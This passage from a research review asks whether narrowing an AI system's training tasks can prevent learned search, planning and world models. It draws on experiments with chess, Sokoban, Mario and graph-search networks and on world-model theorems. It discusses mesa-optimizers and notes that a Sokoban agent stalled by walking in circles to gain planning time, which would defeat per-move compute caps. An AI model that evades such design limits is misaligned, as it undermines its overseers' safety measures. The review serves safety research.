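This suggests that task restriction should limit what the tasks cover as well as how many there are. A network trained on ten thousand tasks that all use the same two inputs would be unable to handle a third input, while training on a few well-spread tasks could let it handle a wide range. Kwon and colleagues also confirmed an earlier finding that a transformer can learn several kinds of regression together faster than it learns any of them alone, apparently because the shared structure is easier to learn. If whether a network generalizes or memorizes depends on which it learns to do faster, adding a second kind of task might produce a general solution sooner than adding more tasks of the first kind.

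Training on more tasks doesn't always improve performance on new ones. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, showed that when the test tasks depend mostly on directions that are weak in the training tasks, test error can rise with the number of training tasks. More tasks can also make a model less accurate on familiar ones. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found this in a learner with fixed features, while a learner that could learn its own features mainly got better at new tasks. A developer who restricts training to fewer tasks may therefore get a model that is slightly better at those tasks, but this isn't guaranteed.

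### General solutions that fade

Several of these experiments found that a network can learn a general solution and later lose it, which researchers call transience. When trained on too few tasks, the small network of Raventós and colleagues first moved towards ridge regression, then turned towards the memorizing predictor. For most task numbers below the threshold, the time before this turn grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces part of this pattern mathematically. In its model, the error on test tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

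Memorizing eventually wins because it fits the training tasks better. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the advantage of a better fit grows with training, while the penalty for complexity stays fixed. Adding tasks delays the switch to memorizing because it raises the penalty, by lengthening the memorized list, and reduces the advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5, so that the advantage grows with the square root of the amount of training. If going from 500 tasks to 1,000 doubled the penalty and halved the advantage, training would have to last 16 times as long before memorizing took over. In their experiments, the delay did grow faster than the number of tasks.

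Gibson and colleagues found an even steeper increase close to the upper threshold. The general solution lasted for a time roughly proportional to one over the square of the difference between 7,000 and the number of chains. By that rule, it would last 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000.

Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on very many tasks eventually memorizes them. Raventós and colleagues trained their small network four times as long and found that, above the threshold, it only moved closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, and argue that the earlier claim is wrong. But under their own formula, the switch to memorizing can take so long that it never happens in practice, so the dispute may matter little for training runs of realistic length.

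Continuing to train on a few tasks until any general solution disappears would be an unreliable way to exploit transience. In Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, the general solution faded when they penalized large weights more heavily in the part of the network that looked things up than in the part that memorized. Their analysis predicts that without a penalty on the lookup part, the general solution stays. Developers also often stop training when the budget runs out or when performance on new cases peaks, and a general solution would be strongest at that peak.

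### Why these experiments are only analogues

Ridge regression is a general rule but not a form of search, because it calculates its coefficients directly from the examples without proposing actions or comparing their results. If anything, the memorizing predictor is closer to search, because it scores every task on its list against the examples. By Vendrov's measure, which counts the candidates a process evaluates, a predictor with 16,384 stored tasks would be much more search-like than ridge regression. The memorizing predictor also differs from a heuristic policy, because it stores tasks rather than responses to situations.

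Regression tasks also have an unusual amount in common, because one short formula solves all of them. Chess, translation and driving may share no comparably simple solution, so a network might need far more tasks before it switched from memorizing to a general procedure, or might never switch. The experiments support the idea that one procedure can replace many memorized tasks as variety grows, but they don't show how many tasks it takes to produce a planner, or whether the procedure would be a planner at all. Experiments that vary the graphs on which a network learns to find paths are more directly relevant to planning, as is a theorem about how a wide range of goals forces an agent to model its world.

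### Training on more levels of a game

Games are a better comparison in one respect, because the network has to choose actions. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. on 100 to 50,000 computer-generated levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Older Mario programs play well by searching with A*, but they need a fast simulator to try out moves. The trained agents had no simulator and chose each move directly from what they observed.

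All the agents earned rewards for making progress and finishing levels. "Runners" earned no other rewards, "killers" also earned them for defeating enemies, and "collectors" for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the share of new levels they won.

| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
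| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

A level counts as won if the agent finished it in any of ten attempts, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

All three kinds of agent did poorly on new levels after training on 100, as task restriction would predict. But there is no obvious threshold, and agents trained on 1,000 levels could already win about half of the new ones. The benefit of more levels depended on the reward. After 10,000 levels, runners barely improved, collectors kept improving, and killers got worse. Every agent trained for the same total time, so those with 50,000 levels saw each one less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that killers may have needed more practice on each level. The killers' drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that too much variety is itself harmful.

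The experimenters varied the number of levels but didn't measure how much the levels differed. What varies between levels may also matter, as in the grid world of Seth and colleagues. An agent might learn less from a thousand Mario levels with the same few obstacles than from a hundred very different levels.

Most research on game-playing agents treats narrow training as a problem to solve. Procgen, for example, is a collection of games with computer-generated levels. In the usual test, which *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes, an agent trains on 200 levels of each game and is then evaluated on an unlimited supply of others. *DiscoGen* (2026) cites generated levels as an effective way to stop agents from merely fitting the levels they have seen. Once someone has written a level generator, adding variety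 takes almost no effort, so a developer who restricts it gives up an easy improvement.

As with CoinRun, winning new Mario levels doesn't show that an agent searches, because training on more levels could simply refine a rule such as running right and jumping over obstacles. In regression, experimenters can compare a network's predictions with two exact formulas, but nobody has a formula for how a searching Mario player would move. Researchers therefore have to look for plans inside a game-playing network to find out whether it plans ahead.

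## Search learned inside a single game or puzzle

Networks trained only on chess, or only on Sokoban, have learned to represent moves several turns ahead and use them to choose the next move. Researchers found this by reading and altering the networks' internal activity. Their results suggest that training a system on one domain doesn't prevent it from learning to search, although the search they found was specific to its domain.

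### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. It normally combines a hand-written tree search with a network that suggests moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network receives one position and gives a probability for every legal move after a single pass through its 15 layers, so any looking ahead has to happen within that pass. Even without the tree search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

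The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them at every layer, so researchers can examine what it stores for each square. In one of their test puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. A pawn has to capture the knight, and a white rook then checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the knight doesn't land on h4.

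Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each had one winning first move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since heuristics might be enough for those, and the ones that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, and sacrifices like the one on g6 were unusually common among them. The findings therefore apply to difficult tactical positions, and Jenner and colleagues didn't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. It may rely on look-ahead much less in ordinary play.

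They had three lines of evidence. For the first, they altered one piece in each puzzle in a way that changed Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. Doing this at layer 10 to the square where the third move lands was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had a smaller effect, equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

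The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, which carry information between positions in a transformer's input (here, squares). One head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination, where the network uses it to score the first move. The network has about 1.5 million numbers controlling such transfers, and Jenner and colleagues set only the one for this transfer to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the damage was at least equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together did much less damage.

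They also found heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, including 22 for knights and 29 for rooks. These heads seem to help the network work out what a piece could do after a future move. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the move's destination. Such interventions did the same amount of damage in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

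The third line of evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's activity. Given the destination of the first move, the probe identified where the player's next move would land, two turns ahead. It was 92% accurate on puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. A probe can only show that information is present, but the other two experiments indicate that the network uses it.

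Leela's training may have encouraged look-ahead more than chess alone would, because this version learned to imitate moves that an earlier network had chosen using tree search. A network that learned only from wins and losses might rely more on heuristics.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares different lines, which is closer to what most people mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disturbing the network's activity on the square of one first move's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other first move. This suggests that the network's choice depends on the later consequences of both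 moves.

Cruz also looked for the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes could find them, but were less accurate for moves further ahead. Accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than for a random network, and Cruz thinks that move is close to the limit of how far Leela can look ahead.

The head that carries information back from the third move sometimes also carries it back from the fifth. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move lands elsewhere, whether this happens at the start of the line or two moves later. Because the head works at different points in a line, it looks more like a reusable procedure than a trick memorized for one position. But it matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and a different head matters more in some longer lines that don't.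 A single general method of looking ahead wouldn't obviously need different heads for these cases.

### Calculation or pattern recognition

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still doubt that Leela calculates. Chess players recognise many combinations by sight, and a network might likewise have stored a knight sacrifice that opens the way for a rook as a single pattern, even though it involves several moves. The network's choice would still depend on h4, because the combination fails if the rook can't safely get there. Disturbing h4 would then spoil the choice, and a probe could predict the rook move, even if the network had never followed a sequence of moves. On this reading, look-ahead is a set of heuristics, some of which cover more than one move.

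A procedure for following moves should still work in unfamiliar positions, while a stored pattern should fail unless training included enough similar examples. Cruz concludes that the chess experiments can't establish whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. Retraining Leela on chess with slightly different rules could help distinguish the two, because a general procedure should need fewer new examples to adapt.

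Heuristics clearly account for much of Leela's play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, Leela first favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks, and reached the winning knight sacrifice only at the end. Playing strength rose slowly through the middle layers and then quickly in the last few.

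Sandmann and colleagues also found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the correct move but the final output was wrong. When they repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these, look-ahead was working much as usual, but later layers had overridden its result in favour of safer-looking moves. They then altered the network's activity to weaken this preference for safety, and the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

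Leela seems to mix look-ahead with habit, as the forum post *Clarifying mesa optimization* predicted for networks in general. If its look-ahead counts as search, finding search inside a network doesn't show that the search controls what the network does. A system whose behaviour looks like simple habit may also be able to find solutions that its habits normally suppress, which matters for safety.

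### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence from Sokoban is stronger because researchers can trace much more of the procedure. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls and floor. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by rewarding it for placing boxes and finishing levels. The network had no planning algorithm and no simulator for trying out moves. Its only unusual feature was that it ran the same layers several times before each move and kept its internal state from one move to the next. A program generated the levels, so the network couldn't succeed by memorizing a response to every board.

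After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels that weren't in its training set. Two systems with built-in planning structures solved 84% and 56%. But an ordinary image-processing network solved 92%, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a network plans.

The effect of extra thinking time was a better clue. When Guez and colleagues let the network process the first board several times before moving, it solved considerably more levels. If the network had only stored responses to boards, seeing the same board again shouldn't have helped.

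In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself by training two kinds of probe on a network of this type. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and the other predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each could also predict that its event would never happen. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later behavior more accurately with each step.

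Bush and colleagues then checked whether these plans guided the player. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as squares never to be used, and the first step of the long route as the next direction to take. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover interventions at each of the network's three layers.

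| Route altered | Using the probe's patterns | Using random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The plans became readable at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. This makes it more likely that the network uses the extra time to improve its plans.

### Walking in circles to gain time

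Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues ran similar tests on harder levels at the same time, reported in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. By altering the network's activity, they could also redirect the box in at least one of the three other directions for 82.5% of the moves they tested. Attempts often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box.

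Six extra thinking steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. Most of the gain came from levels where the network would otherwise have pushed its first box too early and blocked the rest of the solution.

The network had also learned to gain more time to plan. Near the start of a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite a small penalty for every step. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the experimenters retrained it with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty, standing still replaced many of the circles.

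This complicates the suggestion that limiting run-time computation would discourage search. A cap on computation per move wouldn't limit the total if the system could postpone important moves, so developers would also have to limit or penalise delay.

### How the plan forms

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights build these plans. Parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, correspond to directions. High activity in a "right" channel at a square means a box on that square will move right. The weights extend each route one square at a time, starting from both the boxes and the targets, and are biased towards continuing straight over turning. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases its last steps, leaving room for an alternative.

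When two routes for a box compete, the directions suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. The experimenters built a level with two equally good routes, and when they cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. They also erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels.

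Whether this is search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They reported, with low confidence, that the network didn't do this. They couldn't find a value attached to each plan, and the amount of thinking the network needed on a level didn't track the number of positions that A* had to examine. The competition between routes that they described a year later is closer to their definition, but it evaluates plans crudely. Short routes tend to win because they connect a box to its target sooner, and the network doesn't appear to compare their lengths.

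The 2025 paper nevertheless describes the network as a mesa-optimizer because it has an internal planning process and a learned measure of value. This measure, the activity in the path channels, differs slightly from the reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the activity doesn't reflect a route's length. The difference is harmless here because the network usually chooses short routes anyway. It is debatable whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The same activity serves as both the plan and its score, so the network has no identifiable objective separate from the plan.

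The sceptical reading is harder to defend for Sokoban than for chess. The rules for extending a route apply everywhere on the board. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. A network relying on memorised layouts wouldn't generalise this way. Each rule is simple and local enough to be called a heuristic, but together the rules propose routes, abandon blocked ones and choose among the rest, which is what safety researchers mean by search, at least within Sokoban.

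### Shortcuts that keep search from forming

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Kim, He and co-authors, 2024) uses a simpler problem than chess or Sokoban, one that makes it easier to control how much search each example requires. A network receives a list of points and one-way connections, with a start and a goal, and has to name the next point on a path to the goal. The difficulty of an example is its lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network has to follow before it can tell which branch is right.

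They trained small transformers with six layers on 883 million examples each. The examples came from one of three distributions:

- The naive distribution connected points at random, with a limit on the connections into each point. The lookahead was usually one or two, and longer ones were exponentially rarer.
- The star distribution placed the start at the centre of several equally long chains, with the goal at the end of one of them.
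- The balanced distribution used every lookahead up to 20 equally often, in graphs that the experimenters had designed so that heuristics wouldn't help.

The network trained on naive graphs did badly at longer lookaheads, including some that had occurred in its training. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. Only the one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. When the experimenters limited balanced training to lookaheads of 12 or less, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

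Training on hundreds of millions of different graphs didn't produce reliable search when most of the graphs were easy. Training on more tasks therefore doesn't always lead to search, and the number of tasks alone is not a reliable threshold for when it will form. Whether search forms depends on how often the available shortcuts fail. A developer who wanted to discourage search could use a large training set and leave the shortcuts in, but the system would then fail on the cases that need search, which may be the ones its users care about most. Search can also form without a developer deliberately removing shortcuts. Greedy play fails often enough on Sokoban levels that ordinary training on them produced planning.

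### The path-merging procedure

Kim and He also traced how the successful networks found their answers. For each point, the network builds a record of other points reachable from it, and each layer merges some of these records.

Suppose a path runs through points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each point's record initially lists only the next point. At one layer, the network merges the record for 2 into the record for 1, which then includes 3, and the record for 4 into the record for 3, which then includes 5. At the next layer, it merges the record for 3 into the record for 1, which shows that 5 can be reached from 1. The distance covered can double with every layer, from one step to two and then to four. The network does this for all points at once, so it can then pick a neighbour of the start from which the goal can be reached.

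The trained networks didn't always merge the largest records available, because they had more layers than their training examples needed. Kim and He use this to explain why training on lookaheads up to 12 generalized only to lookaheads of 13 and 14.

The procedure works across graphs of a suitable size, but it doesn't propose routes one by one and score them. It still counts as search in John Wentworth's broad sense, since it takes a problem and returns a step towards solving it. Ivan Vendrov's measure, which counts candidates, is harder to apply because the procedure works on every point at once.

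### Whether larger networks search better

Kim and He trained 14 networks from different starting weights for each graph size, keeping the number of layers fixed. As the graphs grew, the chance that a network learned the task at all fell to nearly zero. Larger networks didn't reliably need less training to learn it. Letting networks write out intermediate steps reduced the number of layers they needed, but they still struggled with larger graphs. Kim and He concluded that standard training wouldn't teach future transformers to search robustly, although they allowed that much larger models or a different order of training examples might.

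*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) gives a more optimistic picture of what transformers can learn. It proves that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a simplified transformer to perform depth-first search on a branching tree, which means following one branch to its end, backing up and trying the next. The agent can't see the whole tree. At each step it observes only its position and whether it has reached a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal.

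The transformer has two attention heads. One keeps track of which branches the agent has already tried, and the other detects dead ends and makes the agent turn back. After training on trees with one level of branches, the agent's success rate on deeper trees still falls by roughly a factor of the number of branches for each extra level, because it doesn't yet reliably back up after trying every branch below an intermediate point. Further training on trees with two levels corrects this, and the agent then almost always succeeds on deeper trees, up to the maximum depth the model allows. In an experiment with three branches at each point and trees up to four levels deep, the results broadly agreed with the theory.

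The two papers are compatible because their tasks differ. Kim and He's networks received a complete graph and usually had to find the answer in a single pass, which limits how far they can look. Yang and colleagues' agent can take many steps and use its history as a memory. Their proof also relies on a specially simplified network and on an environment that ends the attempt as soon as the agent repeats a branch. It therefore doesn't show that a standard transformer would learn to search large graphs, or how much scale would help.

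The proof implies that training on shallow problems doesn't necessarily limit an agent to shallow search if it can act repeatedly and remember what it has tried, which is a concern for task restriction. But an agent doing depth-first search in a hidden tree tries branches systematically without predicting where they lead, so it lacks the foresight that makes learned search worrying.

### Whether the search leaves its domain

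A single domain can contain enough variety for search to form. The Sokoban networks whose plans researchers decoded were trained on 900,000 levels, and chess is also highly varied. These experiments therefore don't test the claim that a single long maze could produce a maze-solver. They also don't show how few levels would be enough, because the Sokoban studies didn't compare networks trained on different numbers of levels. Restricting training to one game is therefore not enough to prevent search, though a developer could still hope to prevent it by using only a few dozen levels.

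None of these experiments shows search working outside its domain. The Sokoban network handled larger boards, and the one Bush and colleagues studied formed plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared, but all of these were still Sokoban. The Sokoban plans are directions on a grid, and Leela's heads follow the moves of chess pieces. Getting Leela or a Sokoban network to plan a journey would mean replacing much of its planning machinery.

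The graph networks come closest to a general method, because many problems amount to finding a path through connected states. Kim and He also trained networks on logic puzzles written as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and learning went much as it had with numbered points. But they trained those networks from scratch, so the experiment shows that the same kind of training works in another format, not that a learned search transfers between formats. To use path merging on a new problem, a system would also need a way to turn the problem into points and connections.

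The absence of transfer is weak evidence that learned search is confined to the game it was trained on, because these networks had almost no opportunity to transfer. A Sokoban network, for example, can only take in a board and output moves. A better test would take two networks trained on the same game, one that learned to plan and one that learned mostly heuristics, and retrain both on a different game. If the planning network learned the second game much faster, and probes found that it was using the same planning mechanism, then training on a single domain would have produced something closer to general-purpose search.

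## How wide a range of goals forces an agent to model its world

To plan in an unfamiliar situation, a system usually needs a world model, which is information sufficient to predict how its environment responds to actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent must have such a model if it does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. Their result helps show how far a developer could widen a system's goals before the system had to learn a world model.

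### Goals made of ordered steps

The proof concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks one of at least two actions, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent always sees which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. This last condition excludes Sokoban, where some pushes can't be undone. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, such as a 30% chance that a stiff door opens when a robot turns the handle.

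For the simplest goals, the agent must reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals consist of several such sub-goals in a fixed order, and a goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

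The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot completes a repair 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.5 must complete it at least 30% of the time. The agent also has to be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action given the same goal and history, but there are no other requirements on its design or training.

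### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose we want to know how often the handle works but can only watch what the robot does. We give it a goal with two incompatible alternatives, each of which starts with pressing a button and then trying the handle ten times. If it presses the green button first, the door must open at most k times, and if it presses the red button first, the door must open more than k times. The first button it presses shows which alternative it is pursuing.

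A perfect agent chooses the more likely alternative. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings in ten is about 38%, and the chance of at most three is about 65%. As we raise k from zero, the robot presses red until k reaches three and then switches to green, so we estimate the probability as three out of ten, or 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose the less likely alternative when the two probabilities are fairly close. It could first switch at any k from two to four, so our estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

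Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete model. In their first theorem, Richens and colleagues show that the error for a transition with true probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt at the handle adds two sub-goals, one for trying it and one for the result, and the button adds one more overall. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21, which is why the formula contains the 2 and the n − 1.

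The table shows the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Depth (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

The first row guarantees nothing, because any estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.5. At depth 101, the guarantee is useful even for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could.

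In principle, greater depth can make up for any failure rate below 1. An agent that succeeded only 1% as often as the best possible agent would still need a model accurate to within 0.1 if it maintained that rate up to depth 5,001. Real agents may not manage that. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions using only the goal and the current state, it can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level short of 1 as depth grows without limit.

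The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the error at depth 101 can be 0.014 even with no failures, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method for recovering an agent's world model on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, but the method used only the agents' choices. The average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, yet the error still shrank with depth at about the expected rate. The agents had a built-in procedure for modelling the world and planning with the model, so the experiment tests the recovery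 method but not whether an agent without that procedure would acquire a model.

### Goals that require little or no model

The second theorem concerns agents that care only about the state of the world right after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal for every such goal, we can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from its choices. It has to know which action is most likely to bring about each outcome, but not how likely that is. If turning the handle opens a door more often than pushing does, the agent turns the handle, whether that works 90% of the time or 9%.

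An agent with a single long-term goal also needs to know very little about its world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximizes one reward over any length of time. They calculate how much we learn about the agent's world from seeing its optimal policy, if we start with no idea which world it is in. In bits, this is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Such a world has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so 46 bits is far too little for even a crude estimate of each. The agent may know more than this, but it doesn't need to in order to maximize its reward.

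### How short a task list could be

The first theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only a small fraction of those goals, one for each value of k per transition. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't learn certain sets of simple tasks without learning enough about its world to handle, in principle, any other task. This is a problem for task restriction because a developer could keep the task list short and still force the system to learn a full model.

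The list of goals needed for a full model is short only in relative terms. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), its length grows in proportion to the number of attempts, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 possible transitions, and 50 attempts at each would take about 100,000 goals. That is a tiny share of all the goals of the same depth, but few developers would call it short. All 100,000 goals follow one template, however, so a developer counting kinds of task would count only one.

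The individual goals can also be much simpler. A goal that asks for exactly three openings in ten attempts has 120 alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If our door opens 30% of the time, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one opening (30%), but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (24%). From those two choices, we can infer that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With these goals, the error also shrinks faster as depth increases.

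It isn't clear whether ordinary training tasks have the same effect. Harwood and colleagues call the goals in the original proof unnatural, and few developers would train a robot on a goal like betting on how often a door will open. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also be enough, but they haven't identified one that resembles real training.

If the goals test only part of the world, the agent needs to model only that part. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu and colleagues checked which transitions an agent had modelled accurately in a maze with 625 states. The agent took a nearly optimal route to fetch a key and open a door when these were placed at transitions that passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that failed. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues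 (2026) similarly prove that an agent that does well on most tasks from some range must have a partial model, which covers the actions it can use successfully. Narrow training could therefore leave a system without a model of most of its world, provided its tasks avoid most of it.

### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that acts partly at random still needs a model. Cifuentes extends the first theorem to random policies, as long as δ is below 0.5. The method needs this limit because an agent could choose a button by coin toss and then pursue that alternative as well as possible. It would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choice of button would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for random policies. For P = 0.5, depth 101 and no failures, the largest error is about 0.11 instead of 0.07.

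Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see the true state of the world, but this extension depends heavily on how the goals are defined. The goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. They also have no deadline, so after the first choice the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right states. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals and know nothing about the transitions between states.

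Nayebi's approach to hidden states uses goals about future observations, and needs the agent to do well only on average. To bet well on those observations, an agent must remember any difference in its past that would reverse a confident bet. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end opens in only one of them. A robot that reliably predicts whether the door will open must remember which corridor it entered. If no goal depends on the door, the robot doesn't have to remember the corridor.

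### A world model without search

These theorems concern the information in an agent's behaviour, not how the agent produces that behaviour. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would count as containing a world model, because we could work out the transition probabilities from it. But an agent using the table would be following an enormous heuristic policy, without predicting outcomes or comparing plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that a model exists, not that the agent uses it for planning.

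Forcing a network to model its world doesn't force it to search. Search can also occur without a world model, as in the depth-first agent that Yang and colleagues studied, so preventing a full model doesn't rule out every kind of search.

A world model would still make general-purpose search easier to acquire, since it provides the knowledge of consequences that Rohin Shah considered necessary for search to generalize. But the system would also need a procedure that uses this knowledge to choose actions. Richens and colleagues suggest that world models acquired in this way could explain why some AI systems have abilities they weren't trained for, but their theorems don't establish this.

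Developers could try using the same kind of questions to check whether a narrow system has learned more about its world than they intended. Accurate answers would be good evidence that it has, but poor answers wouldn't rule it out, because an agent with a good model may still plan badly.

### Limiting depth as well as the number of goals

A designer who wants to keep a system from needing a full world model would have to limit both the number and the depth of its goals. Having fewer goals can leave parts of the world out of the required model, but the parts that the remaining goals test may still need accurate modelling. Making the goals shallower lowers the accuracy that the theorems require throughout the model. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues counts separate policies but has no term for depth, so a designer who relied on it alone would miss the need to limit depth.

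What the tasks cover matters as well as how many there are, as in the regression experiments. A hundred goals that all involve the same door require less knowledge of the world than a hundred goals spread over a building.

Limiting depth is less effective in a predictable world. If every action has only one possible result, as in a sliding-tile puzzle, P is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. A single attempt, which is a goal of depth 3, is enough to reveal whether a transition happens. Depth matters most when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent needs to know how often each one occurs.

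Depth counts sub-goals, not the steps needed to reach them, so winning a game of chess has a depth of one however many moves it takes. Neither theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a useful guarantee for goals that have a depth of one but aren't immediate. But networks trained on chess and Sokoban learned to look ahead while pursuing such goals. A designer who wanted to discourage planning would therefore also have to limit the number of steps between an action and the outcome that training rewards.

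Drexler's bounded services limit how long a job can last, but a fast system could work through a hundred ordered sub-goals in a second. A time limit would reduce what the system has to know about its world only if it were extremely short or combined with a separate limit on the number of steps.

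## What a narrow system gives up in capability

Restricting a system's tasks might make it worse at its own job and more likely to fail in unusual cases, and developers might need more systems to cover the same work. If these drawbacks are serious, few developers will accept the restriction, even if it improves safety. The best controlled evidence about performance comes from an experiment in which networks failed to learn a task when trained on that task alone.

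### A task that networks learned only alongside easier ones

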